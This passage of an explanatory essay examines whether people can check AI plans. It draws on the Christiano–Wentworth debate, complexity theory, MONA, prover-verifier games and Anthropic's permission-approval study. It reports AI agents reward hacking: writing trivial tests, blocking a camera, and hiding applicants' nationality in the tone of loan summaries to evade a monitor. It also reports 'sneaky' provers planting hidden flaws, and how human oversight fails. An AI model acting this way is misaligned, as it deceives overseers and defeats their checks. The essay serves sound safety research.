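However, people understand some areas very well. Chemists can be confident that no mixture of ordinary reagents will turn lead into gold, however clever the person or machine mixing them. The apparent absence of visitors from other stars is also weak evidence against an undiscovered way to travel faster than light, since their absence would be harder to explain if one existed.

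These limits are not very reassuring about plans to preserve human values. Such plans work largely through what people believe and want and how they treat one another, and people understand these things much less well than they understand chemistry.

The air conditioner example also leaves out the explanation that a real review would include. The medieval reader could learn the missing fact if someone explained it. A plunger driven quickly down a closed tube heats the air inside enough to light tinder, so a teacher could demonstrate part of the principle without modern equipment. The reader might then approve the design for the right reason.

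But an explanation of why a plan works may not reveal what else it does. In 1930 the engineer Thomas Midgley demonstrated a new refrigerant, a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), by inhaling some and using it to blow out a candle. This showed that it was neither poisonous nor flammable, unlike the refrigerants it was meant to replace. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. The people who approved CFCs understood how a refrigerator works and had checked for the dangers they knew about.

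Refusing the air conditioner would be a false rejection, whereas approving CFCs was closer to a false approval. People had time to discover that mistake and phase the chemicals out, but they might not have that time after approving a powerful AI system's plan.

### Checking in ordinary research

Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky's list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees with much of it, including that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately disempowering humanity. But he calls the claim that people couldn't verify such plans "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". In his experience, checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field of research and development.

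When a reader asked for examples, Christiano gave several:

- A mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. In machine learning, this may take more than reading the paper, such as looking at the code or waiting for other researchers to replicate the results.
- It is easier to tell that someone has written good software than to write it, if the reviewer can use the software, get clear explanations and see good tests.
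- It is much easier to see that general relativity or quantum mechanics explains the known phenomena than to invent either theory.
- Checking that someone has built a good GPU or quantum computer is much easier than building one, especially if the reviewer can run experiments on it.
- Christiano thinks the same is obviously true of philosophy, futurism and alignment research, but says that the evidence there is less objective.

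In most of these examples, the reviewer can test the work or compare it with observations. Christiano thinks that checking is almost certainly easier even when the reviewer has only a chip's design and the process for making it, though he has less firsthand experience of this. The reviewer of a plan to preserve human values would also have only the design, because the plan can be carried out only once. The most similar fields are those without decisive experiments, where Christiano's evidence is weakest.

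Wentworth replied that expertise is often as hard to recognise as to acquire, because much of the difficulty is knowing which questions to ask. Another reader objected that someone with no hacking skills can still see whether a hack works. But a good programmer also considers whether other people can understand and change the code, and a customer who has never maintained software may not know to ask about this.

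Many people read Kempe's mistaken proof of the four-colour theorem. According to MacTutor's *The four colour theorem*, a history from the University of St Andrews, Kempe announced the proof in *Nature* in July 1879 and published it in the *American Journal of Mathematics*. A mathematician named Story read it before publication and simplified parts of it. Kempe later published two improved versions and became a Fellow of the Royal Society.

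Kempe imagined a map on which only one country remains to be coloured, and its neighbours already use all four colours. To free a colour, he took a chain of countries that alternate between two colours, such as red and green, and swapped those colours all along the chain. If the last country has five neighbours, the argument sometimes needs two swaps, one along a red-green chain and one along a red-yellow chain. Either swap is safe by itself. But a green country in one chain may border a yellow country in the other, and making both swaps would then turn both countries red.

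Heawood demonstrated the error in Kempe's proof in 1890 with a map of 25 countries. Kempe himself reported the error to the London Mathematical Society and said he could not correct it. The mistake was therefore easy to confirm once someone had pointed it out. Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin found it again in 1896, apparently without knowing of Heawood's work.

This example supports both sides. Mathematicians took eleven years to find the mistake, but nobody produced a correct proof until 1976, so checking was still much easier than producing. Yet checking was hard enough that nobody in 1885 knew the proof was wrong. Christiano claims that checking is easier than producing, which can be true even if reviewers often make mistakes when they check.

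### Problems that come with evidence

Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory computations need, also supports the idea that checking is easier. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

One problem in NP is whether three colours are enough to colour a particular map so that no two neighbouring countries match. A correct colouring proves that they are, and a computer can check it by comparing each pair of neighbours. A map of 50 countries has at most 144 such pairs, but there are 3^50, or about 7 × 10^23, ways to colour it, so trying them all could take an extremely long time. There are faster methods, but if P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, none of them is quick on every large map, and checking a colouring is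 easier than finding one.

Wentworth (2022), in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, points out that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it is not evidence that solutions are easy to check in general. Wentworth's counterexample is writing a program that eventually stops. Writing one is trivial, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell for every program whether it will stop.

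Even very short programs can be difficult to judge. A program of a few lines can search for positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, such that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, and halt if it finds any. It never halts, but proving that means proving Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years.

Several readers thought Wentworth's comparison was unfair because Turing's result rules out a single method that works for all programs, whereas a reviewer has to judge only one program at a time. One reader suggested a better example, multiplying two large primes. This is easy, but someone who sees only the result would find it very hard to confirm that it is the product of exactly two primes. The difficulty disappears if the producer also hands over the primes, so a reviewer can reasonably insist on seeing them.

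In theory, checking is never harder than solving, because a checker who can solve the problem can ignore the evidence and solve it again. This doesn't help people who are reviewing a plan because they couldn't produce one themselves.

Christiano answered that reviewers don't have to settle every difficult case. If someone asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that is 6.0000001 inches tall, checking the height would take very precise instruments, but the customer can ask for a taller pile. Likewise, someone who asks for a program that halts can send back one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic. Engineers often avoid hard cases this way. Most websites don't let users post raw HTML, the code behind web pages, because it is hard to tell whether a piece of it is harmless, so they offer a simpler format.

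Reviewers can send back every plan they doubt, though they will lose some good ones. Wentworth replied that this protects them from bad plans only when they notice that they are in doubt. An adversary will look for cases that fool both the reviewers and their method, such as a program that seems certain to halt but doesn't. Selecting plans that win approval can favour such cases even if nobody intends to deceive.

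### Proofs, flaws and the absence of flaws

People in this debate use "verification" for three different tasks:

1. Checking a solution that comes with a proof.
2. Confirming a flaw that someone has pointed out.
3. Establishing that no flaw exists.

A coloured map is easy to check because the only possible flaw is a border between two countries of the same colour. Someone who checks every pair of neighbours and finds no such border knows that the map has no flaw. A plan is harder to check because nobody has a complete list of the places where it could go wrong.

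Reviewers who are shown a possible flaw in a plan only have to check whether that flaw is real and serious enough to stop the plan from preserving human values. For their approval to guarantee that the plan is good, they have to rule out every such flaw, including those they have never thought of. Kempe's readers had to rule out every flaw in his proof, whereas Heawood's only had to confirm the one he had found.

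A proof could show that a plan preserves human values in every case, but it would need a specification of those values, and none exists. Reviewers therefore have to search for flaws and decide what to conclude if they don't find any.

One reader of Wentworth's post compared two such searches to classes of problems in complexity theory. Checking that a plan contains no hidden message that would end the world resembles a problem in co-NP, where every "no" answer has a short proof. Someone who finds such a message can show it to others, but there may be no short proof that a plan doesn't contain one.

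Checking whether a series of actions is the first half of a strategy to take over the world could be harder still, and closer to the class PSPACE. Computers can solve problems in PSPACE with a modest amount of memory, but may need an enormous amount of time. A typical example is working out who will win a complicated board game, which means considering every reply to every move. These are only analogies, since nobody has defined a takeover precisely enough to make checking for one a formal problem.

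Christiano agrees that it is hard to show that a program has no security holes. He thinks this is almost entirely because an attacker can put all their effort into hiding one hole, while a defender has to look everywhere. The attacker loses this advantage once somebody says where to look. Christiano says that a correct report of a security hole is quite easy to confirm in practice, and that AI systems could help by producing such reports.

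Christiano looked at some results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that misbehaves. He thought that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone had pointed them out, and asked for examples of attacks that are hard to recognise even then.

The lack of such examples did not reassure Wentworth, because people will usually fail to notice that a report was correct if it is hard to confirm. Wentworth also cited the notorious unreliability of juries as a sign that ordinary people often can't tell when one lawyer has found a real hole in the other's argument. Another reader replied that jurors may instead have misunderstood their instructions or chosen to ignore them.

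Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred. This seems more promising than arguing about flaws that nobody could confirm. Software is a good place to look, because someone who reports a security hole can prove it exists by using it to break in. If the hardest flaws people can find still take only an hour to confirm, that is some evidence for Christiano's view, although it doesn't rule out that a more capable source could produce flaws that are harder to confirm.

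Even if every correct report of a flaw is easy to confirm, reviewers have to decide when to stop looking. A reader described a loop in which an AI system reports a problem, people fix it, and the system looks again. If the system reports nothing, the plan may be free of flaws or the system may have missed some. Fixing one problem can also create another.

How much reviewers can conclude from a clean report depends on how often the search misses a flaw. Suppose half of all plans have a serious flaw, the search finds a serious flaw in 90% of those plans, and it never raises a false alarm. A plan with a clean report then has a serious flaw with probability

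(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%.

If the search catches only half of the flawed plans, the probability is 33%. People can measure the catch rate by planting flaws, but the rate may be lower for flaws that no person would think to plant.

Wentworth and Christiano also disagree about how reliably reviewers must catch problems. Wentworth argues that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. He says that if they faced a death sentence for missing one, hardly anyone would consider themselves competent to review. Christiano replies that nobody would be competent to write papers under such a rule either, and that people can delegate work to AI systems if they have a meaningful chance of catching fraud.

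Relying on checks that catch only some flaws is reasonable for a long series of small tasks, because catching a dishonest supplier even a few times is enough reason to stop trusting it. Such checks are much less reassuring for a single plan that people can't undo, since a 30% chance of catching a fatal flaw, for example, would leave a 70% chance of missing it.

### Fridges and what remains in dispute

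In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traced a much wider disagreement with Christiano to this question. Wentworth's best guess was that Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to verify, and therefore expects that people can hand over much of alignment research to AI. Wentworth expects the results to be bad in ways that people don't notice, because they don't understand what they want or know what to look for.

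Wentworth sees the same thing in household goods. Wentworth thinks thorough research into almost any keyboard, chair or fridge would reveal faults that make its owner's life worse and would have been worth paying to avoid. Buyers don't notice these faults, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. For example, a badly arranged desk and screen may give someone a sore neck hours later, and the cause isn't obvious.

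Many of the replies were critical. Some readers said that Wentworth had argued against the claim that checking is *easy*, when the actual claim is that it is *easier than producing*. They added that someone who overlooks a fault in a chair would probably do worse if they had to build one, and that it is easy to check whether people can sit on a chair, which is what matters most. Wentworth agreed that people can usually buy the properties that they can check, but said that they also care about properties that they can't check.

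Another reader said that when they learn more about popular products, they mostly discover clever features they hadn't noticed. Others found the post vague or thought it misrepresented Christiano, who considers hiring difficult because it is hard to tell whether someone is good at a job. Christiano didn't reply, so the post is better evidence of Wentworth's views than of Christiano's.

Wentworth's fridge example is the most relevant to the approval test. Wentworth argued that most real problems are outside NP, such as finding the fridge that is best by the buyer's own long-term values. Nobody knows how to write a formula that picks out this fridge. Even if an AI system supplied a mathematical proof that a certain fridge was the best, Wentworth couldn't check it, because that would require knowing whether its assumptions about Wentworth's values were correct.

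A reader objected that choosing a fridge isn't a hard problem in the sense of complexity theory, because it isn't a formal problem. Counting the ways to make a logical formula true is probably outside NP, but we can easily describe a very slow method: try every possibility and count the ones that work. Nobody can describe even a slow method for choosing the best fridge. If the buyer could write down a score for fridges that a computer could calculate quickly, the problem would be easy.

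NP and the halting problem help distinguish kinds of checking. They can't show how hard it is to check a plan to preserve human values, because such plans have no specification to check against, and more computing power would not supply one.

Even carrying out a plan doesn't always show whether its parts were sound. Wentworth imagines a company where 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product that the company can launch only once. If the launch fails, a worker may not know whether their part was to blame, and finding out could take a long and costly investigation.

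Both sides accept that some properties are hard to check, but they disagree about how much this matters for AI. One critic accused Wentworth of inferring that "most important properties are hard to verify" from "some properties are hard to verify". Wentworth replied that a single property is enough to cause trouble if human survival depends on it and people can't verify it. Wentworth's candidates for such a property are whether an AI system is strategically deceptive, whether it builds another AI system, and whether its concepts of "human" and "dead" match ours in new situations.

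The critic answered that strategic deception takes many forms, and that people can detect some of them. Developers could then learn which training methods tend to produce deception, and stop using them until they understood the problem better. This could make false approvals less common. But Wentworth is right that one undetected flaw is enough to make an approval false, however many others the reviewers have caught.

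Wentworth thinks the disagreement is testable, but that a test would take a lot of work because it would involve researching many products in depth. He also thinks Christiano is almost certainly wrong, but the examples in the post support far less confidence than that.

### Reviewers that abstain but never err

Christiano's suggestion of sending back anything doubtful raises the possibility of a reviewer that sometimes answers "don't know" but is never wrong. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, a paper for the 2026 FORC conference on responsible computing, proved that an AI system of this kind has a limit. They use three definitions:

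- A system is *accurate* if every answer it gives is correct. It may abstain.
- A group of people *trust* a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every case for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Their theorem states that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. The version about harmful programs is the closest to a review of plans. Suppose that a system S judges whether programs are harmless, meaning that they never enter certain forbidden states. Suppose also that S always finishes and never enters those states itself. Now take a program R that asks S whether R is harmless. If S answers "harmless", R enters a forbidden state, and otherwise R stops without doing any harm. The proof has four steps:

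1. S can't answer "harmless", because R would then do harm and S would have been wrong.
2. R therefore always stops without doing any harm, so it is harmless.
3. S can't answer "harmful" either, because that would be false, so S has to abstain.
4. Anyone who trusts S can follow this reasoning and conclude that R is harmless. They have solved a case that S can't solve.

The paper's main proof is about whether programs halt on every input and uses a similar technique based on work by Kurt Gödel and Turing. Panigrahy and Sharan extend it to planning. They show that for any deterministic system that is accurate and trusted, there is a planning problem that has no solution and to which the system must answer "don't know", although people who trust the system have a short proof that no solution exists.

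The theorem also holds when estimates only have to be approximately right. Panigrahy and Sharan consider systems that always finish and either abstain or estimate the probability that a program will halt to within 0.25 of the true value. For any such system, there is a program that halts with a probability of at least 99% but on which the system always abstains. Training a new system to handle that program doesn't remove the limit, because the same method produces another program on which the new system abstains.

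In the notation of the approval test, G is the set of harmless programs and A is the set that S approves. If S is accurate, A ⊆ G, so S's approval is sufficient to show that a program is harmless. But approval isn't necessary for a program to be harmless, because R is in G and not in A. A program that reviews others this way therefore can't be a perfect test, at least if some of the programs it reviews can consult it.

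The human "proof" in step 4 depends on trusting that S is accurate. If it isn't, R may do harm even though people thought they had proved it wouldn't. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that human reasoning is better than machine reasoning in general, unlike John Lucas and Roger Penrose, who argued that Gödel's results show that machines can never match the human mind. Critics of that argument reply that people can't be certain that their own reasoning is sound either.

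Nobody needs a program like R, so the practical loss may be small. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result is a worst case, and that an accurate and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They suggest, more speculatively, that programs which call on the AI system reviewing them may not be implausible once such systems are general-purpose. But consulting the reviewer doesn't cause the problem by itself. A care plan that includes the step "ask the AI system whether to continue" becomes like R only if it then does the opposite of what the reviewer's answer implies.

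Accuracy is also a weak requirement, because a system that answers "don't know" to everything meets it, much like the panel that rejects every plan. The theorem shows that a reviewer who never errs must sometimes abstain, but not how often. If human reviewers abstain whenever they can't follow a plan, how often they abstain depends on how many of the good plans they can follow.

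## Approving only plans that people understand

One way to fix the approval test is to reject every plan that the reviewers cannot understand. Like any added condition, this rule can only turn approvals into rejections, as long as the reviewers judge the remaining plans as they did before. It can therefore prevent false approvals, but it can also cause false rejections.

Approving only plans that people understand can raise or lower precision, the share of approved plans that are good. Suppose the city's panel approves 100 plans. It understood 60 of them, of which 54 are good, and took the other 40 on trust. If 20 of those 40 are good, the rule raises precision from 74% to 90%, but the city loses 20 good plans. If the 40 came from a system with an excellent record and 38 are good, the rule lowers precision from 92% to 90%, and the city loses 38 good plans to avoid two bad ones. The rule could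 still be worthwhile if one bad plan would do irreversible damage.

Under this rule, reviewers still approve six bad plans that they understood but misjudged. As with CFCs, people can understand why a plan should work without knowing what else it will do. In 1935, Australian scientists released cane toads in Queensland to eat the beetles that were ruining the sugar crop. The plan was easy to understand, but the toads did little to control the beetles, and their poison has since killed native predators across northern Australia.

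If Yudkowsky is right that people cannot check any plan powerful enough to matter, the rule also rejects every plan worth having. Researchers have tried to reduce this loss by getting AI systems to propose plans that people can understand.

### Agents that act on an overseer's approval

In 2014 Paul Christiano described an "approval-directed" agent. In his example, an AI system, Arthur, has a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

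Arthur maximises E[R(a)], where R(a) is Hugh's rating of action a. A goal-directed agent instead maximises E[U(o)], the expected value of the outcome o that the action leads to. In chess, a goal-directed agent plays the strongest move it can find, whereas Arthur plays moves that Hugh would think are strong. By design, Arthur therefore rejects brilliant moves that Hugh would mistake for blunders.

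In return, Christiano expected mistakes to do less damage. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error and resist correction. If Hugh is tired and rates actions carelessly, Arthur merely acts carelessly, and Hugh can fix this by giving a high rating to the action "let Hugh correct the problem". Hugh also has to judge only the actions in front of him, not the entire future of the world.

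Hugh's ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, the expected rating is 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for taking a detour, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh would instead rate the detour 0.999 whether or not the bridge will collapse, Arthur takes the detour, because 0.999 is higher than 0.99.

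The design is also vulnerable to a severe form of selection for approval. If Arthur searches through long sequences of actions for the highest rating, it may find one whose description would persuade Hugh to approve almost anything. Rating one action at a time reduces this risk. It also helps if Hugh is smarter than whatever process generates the options.

Christiano also suggested applying the same rule to Arthur's thinking, so that Arthur would carry out a calculation because Hugh would approve of it. Arthur would have to look for a mistake in Hugh's ratings before he could exploit it, and Hugh would presumably disapprove of the search. Critics replied that the problem remains, since Hugh can misjudge a step of reasoning as easily as an action. Hugh's approval also can't guide every calculation, because working out what he would approve of takes calculations too. Christiano accepted this,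 and pointed out that a goal-directed program also carries out its lowest-level steps without checking them against its goal.

A harder problem is that some actions work for reasons nobody knows. Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without fully understanding how it helps. If Hugh refuses every such action, Arthur will lose out to less cautious systems. But if Hugh approves whatever has worked before, he is rating results instead of reasons, and Arthur can earn high ratings by getting good-looking results in ways Hugh doesn't understand.

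### Training one step at a time

Researchers at Google DeepMind faced this choice between reasons and results when they developed *MONA*, a training method built around approval (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). The method is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. The researchers were most concerned about hacks that take several steps, none of which is enough by itself.

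In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that lead to high reward. An ordinary agent learns to choose the action that maximises

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the current step, the later terms are the rewards for the steps that follow, and γ is a number up to 1 that sets how much the future counts. A reward at the end of a task therefore strengthens the early actions that made it possible, even if nobody understands the connection.

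MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It removes the later terms and trains the agent to maximise

rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. David Lindner, one of the researchers, told the podcast AXRP (2025) that the immediate reward mostly measures outcomes, so it is often zero in the middle of a task. The training works as follows:

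1. The agent takes one action, such as writing tests for a program that it will write next.
2. The overseer scores the action by how much it ought to help, without seeing what happens afterwards.
3. Training makes the agent more or less likely to repeat the action, depending on this score and any immediate reward.
4. The agent takes its next action, and the reward for that action has no effect on how training treats the earlier one.

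Suppose an agent can write thorough tests or trivial ones. The overseer scores both 0.9 because both are correct. The agent's program would pass 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. With γ = 1, ordinary training adds the pass rate to the overseer's score, which gives 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 for the thorough tests and 1.9 for the trivial ones, so it favours the trivial ones. Under MONA, both are worth 0.9, so the agent has no incentive to make its next step easier. It also has no incentive to be thorough unless the overseer rewards thoroughness.

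MONA's main advantage is that it works even when the overseer doesn't notice the trick, since the approval test fails on exactly the plans whose faults reviewers can't see. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the agent's incentive to influence later states and rewards. But the agent still has an incentive to influence its current score, which it can raise by misleading the overseer about the action under review.

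### What happened in the three test settings

Farquhar and colleagues gave both kinds of agent the same rewards in each setting and changed only whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

In the first setting, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a simple programming problem and then wrote the program. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered, and the program's score depended on the agent's own tests. The ordinary agent learnt to write correct but trivial tests and programs that passed them without solving the problem. It scored higher than the MONA agent but did worse on good tests that the researchers had kept back.

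In the second setting, the agent had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the ordinary agent's performance dropped sharply. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without nationality, and the same change did not affect its performance.

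The ordinary agent had hidden the nationality in the tone of its summaries. One applicant was a teacher whose income was only $355 a year more than her expenses. When she was Welsh, the agent wrote that she had "a very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers made her English, it wrote that the same figures left "very little disposable income". A reviewer could understand every sentence of either summary and still not notice that the tone depended on her nationality.

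In a later post, *MONA three month later*, the researchers report that they had accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty in one run, so that it rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The agent still hid it. They suspect that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality, so it found a hidden route to the higher score more easily than an open one. If so, developers can't prevent hidden reasoning just by not punishing open reasoning.

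The third setting was a small grid on which an agent had to push a box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it saw a box go in. An agent could cheat by blocking the camera, which let it push in two boxes and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures from the project's released data for agents that used a neural network. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

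The researchers designed these toy problems to invite a particular kind of cheating, so the percentages don't predict how often a real system would cheat. Another experiment, with two agents bidding against each other in auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude, but the agents ended up bidding honestly under both methods.

### Why the overseer must not look at the results

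Letting overseers see what an action leads to may give them better information, but it can also bring back unwanted behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues tried something like this with the loans. They gave each summary to a fixed model, let that model decide on the loan, and used the result as the approval score, instead of predicting how useful the summary would be. The agent soon learnt to signal nationality through the summary's tone again, because this led the fixed model to better-scoring decisions.

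Approval in MONA therefore has to depend on whether an action *seems* good to the overseer. Relying on someone else's forecast can undo the protection, even if the forecast is accurate. The researchers give the example of an overseer who consults a prediction market, where people bet on how well each loan decision will turn out. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly bet on a high score, and the overseer would then reward the trick without knowing about it.

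MONA removes one of the pressures that push a system towards plans that look good to the overseer but aren't, though it doesn't make the overseer's judgement any more accurate. The system can still find a bad plan by chance, or because the overseer sincerely likes it. The plan to introduce cane toads, for example, would still have been approved.

### What the method gives up

Farquhar and colleagues think AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to reach with MONA, because people did not see the move's advantages beforehand. Keeping an agent from learning strategies that people can't follow rules out wonderful strategies along with harmful ones.

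The agent can still do better than its overseers. The researchers prove that if the approval score equals the reward that an expert would go on to collect after the action, and training works perfectly, the agent will collect at least as much reward as the expert:

V_MONA(s) ≥ V_expert(s) for every situation s.

At each step, a MONA agent picks the best action, assuming that the expert will take over afterwards. The agent could also pick whatever the expert would have done, so it does at least as well as the expert and may do better. People who judge actions well often can't perform as well themselves, and MONA can use their judgement to train an agent that outperforms them.

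The method also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming setting, an agent could look up the expected answers in its own tests and write a program that prints them. A chatbot also needs only one reply to flatter a user. *MONA three month later* describes the method as close to ordinary RLHF, in which raters usually judge one response at a time. MONA would therefore not have prevented the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update.

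Developers therefore have to make each step small enough for people to judge it well. If an agent writes a 10,000-line program in one step, the overseer again has to judge something they may not understand. Farquhar and colleagues say that for very capable systems, the steps might have to be short enough to be a serious constraint, but they can't say how short. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes developers could still mostly catch and correct.

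All this assumes that good approval scores are available. In the original grid experiment, the researchers calculated them from a policy that already did the task properly. Heath replaced them with scores from simple classifiers trained on examples to predict intended and cheating behaviour. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. He also trained these agents for at most about 3,000 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original work, and ran most versions only once. The pilot is therefore weak evidence about MONA's safety, but it is a reminder that whoever provides the approval scores must foresee where the agent's actions will lead.

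### Training a system to write for a weaker reader

Another way to get plans that people can follow is to let the system find its solution by any method and train it to present that solution clearly. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school maths problems.

They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family without it, rewarding only correct answers. The model became much better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made more mistakes and took longer than they had with solutions from before this training.

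The researchers then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover plays two roles. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns rewards for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
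3. The researchers train a fresh verifier on solutions from every round so far, including the sneaky ones, and repeat the process.

They define success by two conditions. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution a prover of this kind could write, so its approval is enough to establish that the prover's solution is correct. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are always correct and the verifier always accepts them.

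Completeness is a much weaker condition than requiring the verifier to approve every correct solution. The verifier can reject any number of correct solutions as long as it accepts the one that the helpful prover writes, which is a good reason to worry less about false rejections. Nothing is lost by rejecting an unreadable sorting program if the same system can write a readable one. Rejecting a correct plan is a loss only when no plan that people can follow would do the same job.

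Over the rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and people became faster and more accurate at judging its solutions. By the end, people judged its solutions about as well as they had judged the untrained model's. This is encouraging because the prover had trained only against a small model, not against people.

However, people also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes. Its early solutions contained obvious nonsense, but later ones were sound except for a single flaw, such as turning one sentence of the problem into the wrong equation. The researchers warn that this part of the human study had design problems, but the result fits the argument about sorting programs. Clear writing helps reviewers find mistakes when the author is trying to be correct, but a dishonest author can also write clearly.

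The size of the verifier mattered. The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were good but hard to read. When it had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have fixed this, but they suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check anything. People who review plans from a far more capable system might be in that position.

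The game also depends on known answers to determine which solutions earn a reward in each role. No such answers exist for plans to preserve human values. If developers used the reviewers' opinions instead, they would be training the helpful and sneaky provers to do the same thing.

### The price of being readable

The helpful prover never became as accurate as the model trained only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracy of about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

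Kirchner and colleagues had suggested separating the reasoning that finds an answer from the proof that presents it, and Kim and Lee built a version of this. They first trained a solver purely for correct answers and then left it alone. A second model, the translator, learnt to rewrite the solver's work so that a small verifier could check it, while keeping the same final answer. On 1,024 school maths problems, the results were:

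| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The tax has almost disappeared, but some of the difference may come from how Kim and Lee ran the ordinary game. They didn't let the prover in that game reason before writing its proof, which they acknowledge could be another main cause of its low score. They also used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, reporting only that the solutions generally became shorter and better organised.

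Translation has a limit that more training won't remove. The solver was wrong 43% of the time, and a translator that keeps a wrong answer has to write a readable argument that contains a mistake. In mathematics, a valid proof shows that the answer is right, however the solver reached it. But a readable account of a plan to care for elderly residents could still leave out harm the plan would cause.

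### Do people refuse what they do not understand?

Making plans readable helps only if reviewers read them and reject the ones they can't follow. Coding agents, which write and run software for users, give some idea of what people do in practice. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, traditionally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August the figure had risen to 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

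A high acceptance rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless. If 97% of the commands are safe, a perfect reviewer will accept 97% of them, but so could someone who accepts commands without looking and occasionally refuses one at random. The rate also doesn't show whether people understood the commands, since a user may accept one because the agent has been reliable all day. To tell these cases apart, somebody has to know which commands were dangerous.

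Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, recruited by a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

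The testers approved 86.4% of unsafe commands, which corresponds to f, the share of bad proposals approved, in the example of the city's panel. If they also approved 97% of safe commands, their approval multiplied the odds that a command was safe by 0.97/0.864, or about 1.12. That is a sixth of a bit of evidence, compared with four bits from the imaginary panel.

The testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But these caveats are unlikely to fully explain such a low result. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the testers most likely failed because they had stopped reading, and probably not because they couldn't understand the commands. A rule against approving what you don't understand can't help people who don't notice that they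 haven't understood it.

Many users skip the test. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and that 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

People were much stricter with plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presented for approval before starting work. This shows that they don't accept everything an agent proposes. It doesn't show how often people refuse plans they can't follow, because some of those users probably understood the plan and wanted something else. People may pay more attention to plans because they see fewer of them, and because a plan is about what they want from the work rather than the details of a command.

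This is a problem for step-by-step supervision. MONA needs small steps because they are easier to judge, but smaller steps mean more decisions, and the testers got worse with every additional request. MONA partly avoids this because its overseers score steps during training, when they can take their time or judge only a sample. Someone who has to approve each step of a running system can do neither. Anthropic made the automatic check the default for most individual and team users in August 2026, but still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

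### What European law requires overseers to understand

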